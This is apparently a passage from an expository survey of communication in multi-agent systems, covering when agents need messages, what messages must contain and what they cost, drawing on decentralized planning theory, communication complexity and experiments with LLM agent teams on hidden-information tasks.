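Even this planner knows only what the agents have observed between them. *Global Coherence* (2026) contains a short proof that messages cannot overcome this limit. A message in the first round depends only on what its sender has observed. A later message depends on that and on earlier messages, so it too depends only on the agents' pooled observations. If those observations are the same in two situations, the conversation and the final actions will also be the same. This holds even if the messages contain proofs, plans or computer code. For the scout with poor eyesight, V₁ is therefore only the larger of q and r.

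Free messages also change how hard it is to find the best joint policy. Pynadath and Tambe studied how hard it is to decide whether a team can reach a given total reward within a given number of steps, and found that it depends on what the agents can see.

| What the agents can see | No messages, or messages that may have a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
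| The agents together see the whole state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| The agents together see only part of the state | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No agent sees anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

These labels name classes of problems, grouped by the computing resources needed to solve them. A problem in P can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. A problem in PSPACE can be solved with an amount of memory that is limited in the same way, though it may take a very long time. For a problem in NEXP, a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, meaning that each addition to the problem may multiply the time needed. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class. No method can solve every case of a NEXP-complete problem in polynomial time.

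Planning for a silent team is hard because the team has to settle its choices for all possible histories at once. An agent with two possible observations, two actions and ten steps can have any of 2,046 different histories when it has to act, so it has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible rules for choosing its actions. A single planner also has many possible histories, but it can take them one at a time, looking ahead from each to pick the best action. Members of a silent team can't do this, because what one agent should do after a given history depends on what its partner would do after every history the partner might have had.

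This makes the value of communication hard to calculate, because V₁ is easier to compute but the NEXP result applies to V₀. It also means that a free channel can help a team in practice even when V₀ equals V₁, because the team may find a good policy with messages that it would never have found without them. These are worst-case results, however, and even a polynomial-time algorithm can be slow, because its running time grows with the number of states. Ten robots on a map of 70 squares have about 3 × 10¹⁸ possible arrangements.

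### Measuring what an agent cannot see

If V₀ is too hard to calculate, a positive lower bound on V₁ − V₀ would at least show that a team needs messages. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026) derives such a bound from what it calls the *coordination information gap*. An agent's gap, I, is how much more information, in bits, it would have about its best action if it saw the whole state instead of only its own observation. A carrier with no sensor and K equally likely sites has a gap of log₂K bits, which is one bit for two sites and two bits for four.

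Let Δ be the smallest loss from one agent's mistake, |A| the number of actions open to an agent and γ the discount factor. The theorem puts the gain from communication at no less than

Δ/(1 − γ) × the sum over agents of max(I − 1, 0) / log₂|A|.

The proof assumes that each state has only one best joint action, and that each agent that departs from it causes a separate loss of at least Δ. The scout and carrier game satisfies both assumptions, with Δ = 1 and γ = 0, and only the carrier has a choice to make. This makes it easy to compare the bound with the true value.

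| Sites | Carrier's gap, in bits | Lower bound from the theorem | Actual value of a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 256 | 8 | 0.875 | 0.996 |

The bound is correct but loose, and for an agent with only two actions it is always zero, because the agent's gap can't exceed one bit. The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. For the carrier without a sensor, the inequality is h(P) + P log₂(K − 1) ≥ log₂K, where P is the probability of choosing the wrong site and h(P) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the choice is right. Only P = 1 − 1/K satisfies this, and that is exactly the value of a message. For two sites and a sensor, the same inequality gives P ≥ 1 − q, which is also exact. The theorem then replaces h(P) with its maximum, one bit, to get a simple formula, which causes most of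 the looseness.

More importantly, the bound is valid only if the agents' pooled observations reveal the best action. The theorem treats the team with messages as if it always knew that action, but a remark in the proof wrongly claims that the inequality also holds when it doesn't. With four sites and a blindfolded scout, the carrier's gap is still two bits and the formula still gives one half, but the value of a message is zero. In tasks with several steps, the proof also requires that a mistake never put the team in a better position later.

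In the two doors game, the gap is zero because nothing is hidden and, once the pair has settled on "both left", each agent knows its action. This is correct for a pair with a convention, but two strangers would gain one half from a message. The gap misses that gain because it measures missing facts, not a missing agreement. The assumption of separate losses also fails here, because if both agents depart from "left", they match on the right and lose nothing.

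Amoh and colleagues also apply the idea to a simulated hospital, where three specialists treat 100 patients. Each specialist sees only the risks in their own field and chooses a low, medium or high intensity of treatment, which counts as 0, 1 or 2. A specialist who treats a patient from another field incurs a penalty of 1.5 times the hidden risk times the intensity. Amoh and colleagues conclude that the loss from silence is at least proportional to the hidden risk and to the share of patients outside the specialist's field. But their proof assumes a given average intensity above zero under silence. A silent specialist could avoid this penalty by giving low-intensity treatment to every patient from another field. Those patients might improve less, but the proof doesn't include a calculation of how much less, so it does not establish how well the best silent policy would do.

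Trained agents provide only indirect evidence of V₀ for the same reason. In a later version of the hospital tests, the best agents with messages averaged 29.3 and agents without messages averaged −81.6. Training collapsed in three of the ten silent runs, which accounts for part of the difference. When agents had to spread out over landmarks in another test, the silent method did better than the new communicating method with five agents but worse with eight.

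### Dividing a task into parts

Engineers often have a task with no reward to compare, only a set of events that must happen in a permitted order. Communication is then strictly necessary if the machines cannot each follow their own part of the task without knowing about the rest. *Communicate only when necessary* (Karimadini and Lin, 2011) gives conditions under which they can.

In one example, conveyor Belt A drops material onto conveyor Belt B, which carries it to a bin. Belt B must start before Belt A, or material will pile up. When the bin is full, Belt A must stop first so that Belt B can clear itself. Each belt's controller detects when its own belt starts and stops. Belt A's controller also detects when the bin is full, and Belt B's controller detects when the bin is empty. Neither controller can tell whether the other belt is running, so the two can't keep to the right order.

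Karimadini and Lin show that the belts must share one of the two starts and one of the two stops, which gives four possible choices. In their model, a shared event can take place only when every machine that shares it is ready, so sharing an event means more than sending a message about it. If the belts share "Belt A starts", Belt A cannot start until Belt B has started.

The general conditions are necessary and sufficient for dividing a task of this type. Whenever the task involves a choice between two events, or an order between them, at least one agent must have both events in its own set, unless the choice or order makes no difference to what may follow. When each agent follows its own part, their combined behaviour must also include every sequence the task permits and no others. If one machine's event has to fall between two of the other machine's events, sharing the middle event settles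 both orders with one link, whereas sharing the outer events would take two.

Sharing another event can break the requirement about combined behaviour, and the procedure may then have to share still more events. Sharing every event always works, but it puts the machines back under central control.

The model has no clock, which excludes some solutions that work without messages. If the belts had synchronised clocks, they could follow an agreed schedule, with Belt B starting at nine o'clock and Belt A ten seconds later, without exchanging messages. A well-timed stop is harder to schedule because only Belt A's controller detects that the bin is full, and the time it takes to fill may vary. Belt B could run for longer than the slowest possible filling, but some of that running would be wasted.

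Classical planning, in which the planner knows the starting state and the effect of every action is certain, has a related way to find where agents' plans interact. In *From One to Many*, Brafman and Domshlak call a fact internal to an agent if no other agent's actions affect it or depend on it. An action is private if it involves only internal facts, and public otherwise. When several trucks deliver packages, driving is private, because no truck's actions depend on where another truck is. Loading or unloading a package is public if more than one truck can load or unload it at that place. Each truck's plan becomes a series of public actions, which they call coordination points, separated by private actions that the truck can plan by itself.

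This division makes planning easier. In their method, the amount of computation grows exponentially only with the largest number of coordination points that any agent needs and with a measure of how densely the agents' actions affect one another. If both stay fixed, adding more agents increases the computation only polynomially.

A message could matter at a public action, but the agents do not necessarily need one there. Under Brafman and Domshlak's assumptions they never do, because a planner can fix the entire timetable in advance and nothing will go wrong. If trucks can be late, the second truck may need to know whether the package has arrived. But it can look when it gets there, so a message helps only if the truck would have done something else in the meantime had it known the package was late.

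### Tasks that need fewer messages than they seem to

Robots that could collide also don't always need to exchange messages. *QueryPOMDP*, by Melo, Spaan and Witwicki, describes two robots that start on opposite sides of a narrow doorway, each with a goal on the other side. A collision in the doorway brings a large penalty. Each robot can ask where the other is, but in most squares the answer would not change its next move. When each question also carried a penalty, the robot studied asked only near the doorway.

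They then compared pairs of robots on eight maps. In the silent pairs, each robot followed the best route for a robot alone on the map. As an upper limit, the researchers also calculated the score of robots that always saw each other's position.

| Map | Squares | Silent pair | Pair with a full view | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 3 | 20 | 1.92 | 6.61 | 4.69 |
| Map 1 | 21 | −1.83 | 5.79 | 7.62 |
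| Map 2 | 36 | 0.90 | 5.25 | 4.35 |
| isr | 43 | 6.66 | 6.82 | 0.15 |
| mit | 49 | 2.96 | 3.18 | 0.22 |
| pentagon | 52 | 5.64 | 7.61 | 1.97 |
| cit | 70 | 5.31 | 5.31 | 0.00 |
| suny | 74 | 5.28 | 5.30 | 0.01 |

The last column is an upper bound on the value of communication, because messages can't do better than a full view and the best silent policy is at least as good as the one tested. On the two largest maps, the robots rarely get in each other's way, and messages are optional. On the small maps, the figures show that robots must take each other into account, but not that they must talk. The silent pair didn't account for each other, and a rule such as "the robot from the west goes first" might have recovered part of the loss. Robots that could ask questions scored 5.13 on Map 1 even after a penalty for asking, so messages were at least a good solution there.

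In *Challenges for Multi-Agent Coordination Theory Based on Empirical Observations*, Lesser and Corkill (2014) warn against inferring from a task's structure that agents need to communicate. They report an observation by Hala Mostafa, whose doctoral work included scenarios with Mars rovers. The rovers' activities affected one another in ways that suggested they would benefit from sharing their states, but Mostafa found it very hard to construct specific cases in which the best strategy required any communication.

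The evidence for this is a private communication about one class of problems, so it is a poor guide to how common such cases are. Lesser and Corkill add an earlier result by Ping Xuan and Lesser, who began with the best policy for agents that always know each other's states. To carry it out, each agent would have to report its state at every step. Xuan and Lesser found that, at least in examples with two agents, the team could drop many of these reports and still act optimally. When each agent also assumed that the other was in one of its likely states, given its policy, the team could drop many more reports with only a slight loss.

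Lesser and Corkill suggest two reasons, which they offer as hypotheses. Only a few of the interactions between agents matter much, so agents are often more loosely connected than a full list of their interactions would suggest. Agents can also often do their own work in several different orders, and a good joint plan can choose orders that keep them out of each other's way. In terms of the four conditions, the rovers' best actions do depend on one another, but either each rover can infer enough from the plan or a wrong guess does little harm. Lesser and Corkill call for a theory that would predict how much communication a task needs from its description.

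Some learning agents are now designed to communicate only in tasks that require it. Those in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) exchange compressed summaries of what they observe in such tasks and act without messages in others. Most learning methods that include a communication channel need messages both during and after training.

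The need to communicate can also change with the amount of work. Lesser and Corkill report that simple coordination strategies work well when agents have very little to do, when they have far too much, or when their behaviour is highly unpredictable. More elaborate strategies are worthwhile at intermediate loads, or when agents can predict one another reasonably well.

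## What a message must contain

The scout needs only one bit to tell the carrier where the load is, and can leave out everything else it has seen. In other tasks it is harder to know what to leave out, and a message that looks reasonable can be worthless.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a simple example. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. The order and the delivery are independent, and each is equally likely to be either type. The agents want to know whether the types match. Suppose each tells the other how probable a match seems. Both report 50%, because whichever type an agent knows about, the other type is equally likely to be the same or different. Both reports are correct, but the agents know no more than before. If one agent instead names the type it knows about, the other can tell whether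 they match.

### What a probability leaves out

Chu and Shen turn this example into a general measure. They score a forecast by its *log loss*, −ln p, where p is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% loses ln 2, or about 0.693, and a fully confident forecast that proves right loses nothing. Let Y be the outcome, S the information that all the agents share, U everything they have observed privately, and P the probabilities they would report if they all calculated perfectly. The information lost by reporting probabilities is

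Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U).

H(Y | S, P) is the average log loss of the best possible forecast from the shared information and the reports. H(Y | S, U) is the same quantity when the forecast uses the observations themselves instead of the reports. For the connectors, Δ is 0.693 − 0, so the reports lose all the information the observations hold about Y. Since both terms are for the best possible forecast, more capable agents can't reduce Δ.

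Δ is zero when the observations would add nothing to the reports. This is always the case if the agents' private observations are independent of one another given the outcome and the shared information. The scout with poor eyesight meets this condition because its mistakes are independent of the sensor's. It can send only its probability that the load is north, and the carrier can combine that with the sensor reading without knowing what the scout saw.

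To combine such reports, the receiver converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). If O_S is the odds from the shared information alone, the combined odds are

O = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ) / O_Sⁿ⁻¹.

The division is needed because every agent has already counted the shared information. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and an inspection that is right 75% of the time indicates a fault. Three agents know this, and each also has a sensor that is right 70% of the time. Two sensors indicate a fault and the third does not. The odds from the inspection are 3 to 1, so two agents report 87.5% (odds of 7) and the other reports 56.25% (odds of 9/7). The formula gives 7 × 7 × 9/7 ÷ 3² = 7, or 87.5%, the same as combining the inspection and the three sensor readings directly. Without the division, the answer would be over 98%, and a plain average would be 77%.

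The connectors fail the condition, because anyone who knows that the types match can infer one from the other. But the condition is not necessary. Suppose customers order type A 60% of the time and type A arrives 70% of the time. The agent who knows the order reports a 70% chance of a match if the order is for type A and 30% otherwise. The other agent reports 60% if type A arrived and 40% otherwise. A receiver who knows these figures can infer the type from each report, so Δ is zero. Reports lose information when observations that should lead to different conclusions produce the same numbers.

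Chu and Shen tested language models on tasks of both kinds. In a monitoring task like the example above, two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model reported probabilities that gave the correct combined answer for all 32 possible patterns of readings. In a compatibility task, one agent saw an order's requirements and another saw a product's specifications, both listing a connector type, a capacity and a temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When a fixed rule passed the specifications themselves to a model, the model was right in all 60.

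The shortfall comes from the format. There are 64 possible combinations, four of which Chu and Shen used for development. Only 18 of the 64 are compatible, so always answering "incompatible" is right 46 times. Checking all the combinations shows that no rule using only the two probabilities can beat 46, because the probabilities vary with capacity and temperature but not with the connector.

Chu and Shen also varied Δ across nine versions of another task. For the larger Qwen model, the measured penalty for reporting probabilities was within 0.020 of the predicted loss in all nine. The smaller model's penalty differed more from the prediction because the model made mistakes both in estimating probabilities and in reading the full evidence.

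### Counting the bits

*Some complexity questions related to distributive computing* (Yao, 1979) founded communication complexity, the study of how much separate parties must communicate to compute something together. In Yao's set-up, two people each know one whole number and want to compute something that depends on both. They take turns sending each other bits according to an agreed procedure, and Yao asked for the smallest number of bits that any procedure needs, ignoring computing time. If they want to know whether the sum of their numbers is odd, one bit is enough however large the numbers are, because the second person needs to know only whether the first number is odd.

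The standard example of a hard case is a lookup problem that computer scientists call INDEX. One agent has a table of K bits, and another wants to know a single entry. In Chu and Shen's version, the table is a manual that lists, for each error code, whether a machine needs service, and the other agent knows which code has come up.

If only the agent with the manual may speak, it has to send practically everything, because it doesn't know which entry matters. If it always sent K − 1 bits, it would have 2ᴷ⁻¹ possible messages for 2ᴷ possible tables, so two different tables would share a message. A receiver who needs an entry where those tables differ would give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them.

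Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, proves that the message must still grow in proportion to K even if the agents can toss coins and sometimes get the answer wrong. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) gives a shorter proof using information theory. If the table holds K random bits, the receiver starts with one bit of uncertainty about each entry. If it can then name any entry with an error rate of at most δ, Fano's inequality limits its remaining uncertainty about each to h(δ) bits, the uncertainty about whether its answer is right. The message must have removed the rest, so it contains at least K(1 − h(δ)) bits. For a table of 1,024 entries, that is at least 84 bits if the receiver may be wrong a third of the time, and at least 941 bits if it may be wrong 1% of the time.

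The problem becomes easy if the agent with the code speaks first. Naming one of K entries takes log₂K bits, rounded up, and the reply takes one more, so a table of 1,024 entries requires 11 bits in total. From the question, the agent with the table learns which of its facts matter, and it could not have learned this from the table alone.

### Insufficient formats, poor selection and poor use

Chu and Shen distinguish three things a team needs. *Sufficiency* means the message format preserves what the decision requires. *Selection* means the sender picks the relevant facts and sends them. *Use* means the receiver draws the right conclusion from what arrives. The results for the larger Qwen model show a shortfall in each.

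| Task | What the receiver worked from | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | Two probabilities | 44 of 60 |
| Compatibility | The specifications | 60 of 60 |
| Lookup, 16 or 64 entries | As many entries as fit into 64 tokens | 74 of 100 |
| Lookup, 16 or 64 entries | The entry for a code sent beforehand | 100 of 100 |
| Lookup, 1,024 entries | The whole table, with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning | 22 of 25 |
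| Lookup, 1,024 entries | The whole table, with up to 32,768 tokens of reasoning | 25 of 25 |

In the smaller lookup tasks, a simple program sent entries in order, each with its code, until it reached the limit of 64 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). Seven entries fit, and they included the right one in 29 of 100 cases. In the others, the model had to guess. When everybody knew the code from the start, both this method and asking were right every time, so the advantage of asking came from the sender not knowing the question.

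The benefit also depended on how the sender wrote the entries. Sending 64 entries with their codes takes 460 tokens, but packing them into hexadecimal digits, each standing for four entries, takes about 30. The whole table then fits, and the model answered all 50 sampled cases correctly without asking anything. At these sizes the obstacle was the wasteful notation, and the limit from communication complexity would matter only for larger tables.

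A program that sends entries in order makes no choices, so the figure of 74 is weak evidence of whether language models select well. Another test in the compatibility task is more informative, because two agents took turns choosing which specifications to send. The larger Qwen model was right in 53 of 60 cases. In all seven errors, a necessary fact was missing, and the same model answered correctly when it had every fact. The rules of the exchange were partly to blame, since the first speaker could have sent its three relevant facts within its 21-token limit, but its instructions advised sending at most two.

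Agents can also fail to ask for the information they need. Gemma 4, a small model from Google, left out the error code in 32 of 50 lookup exchanges. It was right in 35 exchanges, compared with 37 when the program sent entries in order. It was right in all 16 exchanges where both the code and the correct entry reached the reader.

The receiver of the 1,024-entry table had all the information it needed and still made three mistakes, so those mistakes came from using the message poorly. The same message led to 25 correct answers when the model had more room to reason. Packing a message tightly saves tokens but leaves the receiver with more work.

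### Groups whose members hold different facts

Chu and Shen's tasks are artificial, and most of their messages follow a strict format. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) studies freer discussion with HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions. It adapts a design that the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985 for experiments on human groups. The facts that all the members know point to a wrong option. Each member also knows something the others don't, and the correct option becomes clear only when they combine these facts. Nobody tells the members that their information differs.

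In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village. The bridge to West City and the tunnel to East Town both look usable, while a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill. As with the connectors, an agent can't tell how much its fact matters from that fact alone.

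Across 15 language models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues then made each agent state everything it knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ordinary language was evidently good enough for sharing the facts, and the models could use them once they had them. The groups had failed because agents didn't select the right facts to share.

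Asking agents to be more open helped less than structuring their discussion. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 23.3% of the time without special instructions, 36.7% when told that their information differed, and 46.7% when told to share all of it. In the structured discussion, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong for two rounds, then summarised the evidence before voting. This raised accuracy on the 18 tasks to between 73% and 80% for three models.

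The 30.1% figure is not a general failure rate, because Li and colleagues generated most of the tasks automatically and kept only those on which GPT-4.1 agents did badly with partial information. Their standard instructions also limited each message to one or two sentences, which discourages agents from listing facts. Human groups had trouble too. On three of the tasks, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people with all the facts reached 60.4%.

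A newer model shows the same pattern. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) ran the HiddenBench discussions with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Groups of agents voted correctly 24.6% of the time, compared with 89.7% for the model when it had all the facts. A search for exact wording found only 1.7% of the agents' private facts stated in full, though it would have missed paraphrases. A model that read the full transcript was right 25.6% of the time, compared with 35.9% for one that read nothing about the discussion.

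Telling agents to send whatever is relevant does not fully solve the problem. Imel and colleagues designed decision problems in which some true facts favour the wrong option. For example, a scanner supplier may have passed every safety inspection but taken nine days to answer urgent repair calls, and both facts are relevant to the buyer's criteria. When the misleading facts were common knowledge and the useful ones private, accuracy was 23 to 31 points lower with a short set of notes chosen by a perfect test of relevance than with notes that kept the rarest facts first. When the misleading facts were private, keeping the rarest did badly. Accuracy depended on the balance of evidence that the notes preserved.

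The models also misused the notes, which listed which agents had stated each fact. They gave extra weight to facts that many agents had stated, although the researchers had given those facts to every agent. When the useful facts were private, removing the agents' names from a complete set of notes raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 72.8% to 97.2%.

A controller can compensate for some of this by asking questions on the group's behalf. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes one that monitors a discussion for disagreement, repetition and early consensus. It can challenge the leading answer, ask for clarification, or request an unshared fact from the agent who has spoken least. On HiddenBench-style tasks, it improved accuracy over fixed and unstructured discussion.

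Choosing what to send is not always the main difficulty. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 computing problems, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, among 2 to 100 agents. The best of three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged a success rate of 36.9%, although the agents exchanged data actively and often in sensible patterns. Among the runs whose logs the researchers classified, agents answered before hearing from enough others in 37.2%, ended with different answers in 29.9%, and miscalculated from complete data in 28.6%. Some runs had more than one fault. Agents probably shared more readily here because the task makes it obvious that the others hold the rest of the data.

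Whether a message is sufficient also depends on the question. "The connectors match" settles whether an order is correct, but doesn't help someone who later has to order a spare. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical and disaster-response cases containing planted false evidence. Groups of agents answered 64.7% of the immediate questions correctly, but scored 43.1% on reconstructing an accurate shared record of the case. When models later wrote broader clinical plans from records that still contained errors, 43% of those plans were inconsistent with plans based on the correct record.

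## The cost of communicating and the decision to speak

A message that contains everything the receiver needs can still leave a team worse off if sending and reading it use up more than the team gains from it.

### What a message costs

In 2002 the robot dogs in RoboCup, a robot football tournament, gained wireless networking. Carnegie Mellon University's team first had every robot broadcast everything it knew about the field. Roth (2007), in *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams*, reports that messages took half a second on average to reach every teammate, and sometimes five seconds. The robots had no synchronised clocks, so they struggled to tell whose sighting of the ball was latest. Messages arriving 20 times a second also overloaded their small computers, and after a few minutes the robots slowed down and occasionally crashed. The team then had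 each robot report its own position twice a second, and the ball's position only if it had seen the ball since its last message. With these rules, the team won its league that year.

The robots' broadcasts use bandwidth and time, and take up the receivers' attention. Transmitting also drains batteries, and an agent that has to stop work to talk loses the work it would have done in that time. Wu, Zilberstein and Chen, in *Multi-Agent Online Planning with Communication*, give the example of robots underground or on another planet, which may have to travel to a particular place before they can transmit.

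Language models use tokens both to write a message and to read it. In a shared conversation, each agent reads everything that came before its turn. Over ten turns of 500 tokens each, the agents write 5,000 tokens and read 22,500 tokens of earlier turns.

*HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares one copy of a small Llama model with three copies that debate each question over two rounds. The single model generated about 114 tokens per question and the debaters about 1,250. Averaged over eight sets of questions, the single model was right 46.2% of the time and the debaters' majority vote 51.7%, so debating raised accuracy by 5.5 points and used eleven times as many tokens. Mou and colleagues then trained the model to write only its conclusions in words and to pass on its reasoning as a few lists of numbers, which people cannot read. The trained debaters used 72 tokens and were right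 58.1% of the time. Debaters that had the same training but wrote everything in words used 505 tokens and were right 59.4% of the time.

### Weighing the gain against the cost

A message is worth sending if its expected gain exceeds its cost. In the scout and carrier game, a message raises the expected reward by 1 − q if the carrier's sensor is right with probability q. If each flash of the lamp costs c, in the same units as the reward, flashing red or blue every time is worthwhile when c is less than 1 − q.

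The lamp is worth using at a higher cost if darkness also has a meaning. If the scout flashes only for north, no flash means south, and the average cost is c/2. This is better than relying on the sensor whenever c is less than 2(1 − q). If the scout can see what the sensor shows, it needs to flash only when the sensor is wrong. The average cost falls to c(1 − q), and a flash is worthwhile for any c below 1.

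| Cost of a flash (sensor right 90% of the time) | Never flash | Flash every time | Flash only for north | Flash only when the sensor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
| 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

These savings depend on a reliable channel. If the lamp breaks, a carrier that takes darkness to mean south is right only half the time, while one that takes it to mean "trust your sensor" is still right nine times in ten.

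If a message takes d steps to arrive and the discount factor is γ, the carrier should wait for it only if γᵈ exceeds q. With γ = 0.95 and the same sensor, the carrier should wait two steps but not three.

### Why agents decide while acting

In a longer task, working out in advance when each agent should communicate is as hard, in the worst case, as planning for a team that cannot communicate. A high enough cost rules out every message, so a method that works for any cost must also solve the problem without messages. When messages are free, agents can share everything, but when messages have a cost, the planner has to consider every message an agent might want to send. Wu and colleagues point out that there are as many of these as there are possible histories of observations, and that the number grows exponentially with time.

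In *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, Goldman and Zilberstein simplify the problem by letting two agents work separately between exchanges. When either agent communicates, both share everything they have observed, at a single cost, and then both know the whole state. For each state, the planner needs only a separate plan for each agent and a time for the next exchange. The method assumes that neither agent's actions affect what happens to the other, and it may miss the best joint policy. But if each agent heads for its own goal between exchanges, the computation needed for planning grows only polynomially with the number of states.

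Another approach is to plan as if messages were free, then let the agents decide while acting which messages they can skip. Roth notes that an agent in the middle of a task has to consider only the history it has actually observed, not all the histories it might have had.

### Leaving out reports that change nothing

Lesser and Corkill cite *Multi-Agent Policies* (Xuan and Lesser, 2001), which shows how agents can drop reports. It starts from a plan for agents that report to each other after every step. An agent may stay silent if the plan gives it the same next action in every situation it still considers possible.

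In one example, agents X and Y have each observed one of three results. The table gives the plan, with X's next action as a capital letter and Y's as a lowercase letter.

| | Y saw result 1 | Y saw result 2 | Y saw result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X saw result 1 | A, a | A, a | A, b |
| X saw result 2 | A, a | A, a | A, b |
| X saw result 3 | B, a | B, a | C, c |

Each agent should do A after result 1 or 2, whatever the other saw, and needs to know the other's result only if its own is 3. Xuan and Lesser therefore have each agent speak when it sees result 3, which leads to an exchange in five of the nine cases.

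The table shows that the agents can communicate even less and still follow the plan exactly. Suppose that only X speaks, and only after result 3. If Y has seen result 3 and hears nothing, it can conclude that X saw result 1 or 2 and do b. The agents then talk in only three of the nine cases.

To use silence in this way, the agents must agree on which situations it rules out. Xuan and Lesser have each agent keep track of a *common belief state*, the set of situations that an outsider could not rule out after overhearing every message but seeing nothing else. Each agent can calculate this set without communicating. The set shrinks to the true situation after an exchange, but if neither agent speaks, it contains every situation in which both would have stayed silent.

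This method assumes that the agents' pooled observations reveal the whole state, but agents often remain uncertain even after sharing everything they have observed.

### The tiger problem

Researchers often study such agents with the multi-agent tiger problem, which Ranjit Nair, Milind Tambe and colleagues introduced in 2003. A tiger is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door, and treasure is behind the other. At each step, each of two agents can listen or open either door. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, and the agents' errors are independent. Neither agent learns what the other heard or did. When either agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

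| What the agents do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 9 |
| One opens the tiger door, the other listens | −101 |

Like the carrier, the agents need a fact. As in the two doors game, they must also choose the same door.

Suppose both agents have listened once and have one action left. They heard the sound on the same side with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. If each opens the door opposite the sound it heard, they open different doors about a quarter of the time and earn 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100, or about −12.2, on average. If they don't communicate, their best option is to listen again, which earns −2.

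If one agent reports what it heard, both can open the opposite door and earn 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5, which is 11.5 more than they would without the report. If both agents report, they can open a door when they heard the same side and listen otherwise, which earns 12.8, only 3.3 more than with one report. The second agent can instead reply only if it heard the opposite side, so that silence means it heard the same side. The pair still earns 12.8 but sends 1.26 messages on average instead of two.

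Roth developed a method for such problems with Reid Simmons and Manuela Veloso. In this round of the tiger problem, it works as follows.

1. Before the game, a planner calculates the value of each joint action for each belief about the tiger, as if messages were free.
2. During the game, each agent keeps a list of every belief the team would hold if it pooled its observations, using only what both agents know. After one round of listening, the agents have both heard left with probability 0.3725, both heard right with probability 0.3725, and heard different sides with probability 0.255.
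3. Each agent finds the joint action with the highest average value over the whole list, ignoring what it heard itself. Both agents get the same answer, which is to listen again for −2, since opening either door together would earn −15.
4. Each agent then checks whether its own observation would change that choice. An agent that heard left removes "both heard right" from the list. The best joint action is now to open the right door, for 9.5, and the agent speaks if a message costs less than the gain of 11.5.
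5. After a message, both agents shorten their lists in the same way and repeat the check.

At step 4, both agents would decide to speak, so they send two messages unless they take turns. At step 3, a silent agent never acts on anything its partner does not know, which prevents the agents from opening different doors. This rule also leaves some information unused, and Roth guarantees only that the agents coordinate, not that they act optimally.

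The list of possible beliefs can also become very long. With two agents and two possible sounds, it can quadruple at each step without communication and reach about a million entries after ten. Roth acknowledges that the algorithms were too demanding for real robots at the time. One version keeps only a random sample of the possible beliefs.

### Speaking only when something is wrong

Wu and colleagues keep the calculation manageable in another way. Each agent keeps an identical pool of histories that the team might have had, and works out the same joint plan from it. When an agent would do the same thing next after two histories, the agents keep only one of them, which can discard the history that really happened. If an agent then observes something to which the pool gave a probability of less than 1%, it concludes that the pool is wrong. The agents exchange their full histories and start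 again from the true one. If the channel is down, they can carry on and talk later.

Wu and colleagues compared this rule with Roth's method, using a sample of 100 beliefs, and with teams that always or never communicate. The table shows average rewards over 100 steps and the percentage of steps with communication.

| Task | Always share | Speak on contradiction | Roth's method | Never speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
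| Sharing a radio channel | 90.6 | 90.4 (0%) | 90.0 (0%) | 90.0 |
| Meeting on a grid | 24.7 | 17.1 (12%) | 14.9 (78%) | 15.3 |
| Pushing boxes | 880.5 | 442.0 (12%) | 296.5 (60%) | −16.0 |
| Football, small field | 1,933.6 | 1,933.9 (15%) | 1,441.6 (31%) | 1,157.8 |
| Football, larger field | 1,808.2 | 1,679.5 (27%) | 1,044.4 (71%) | 803.6 |

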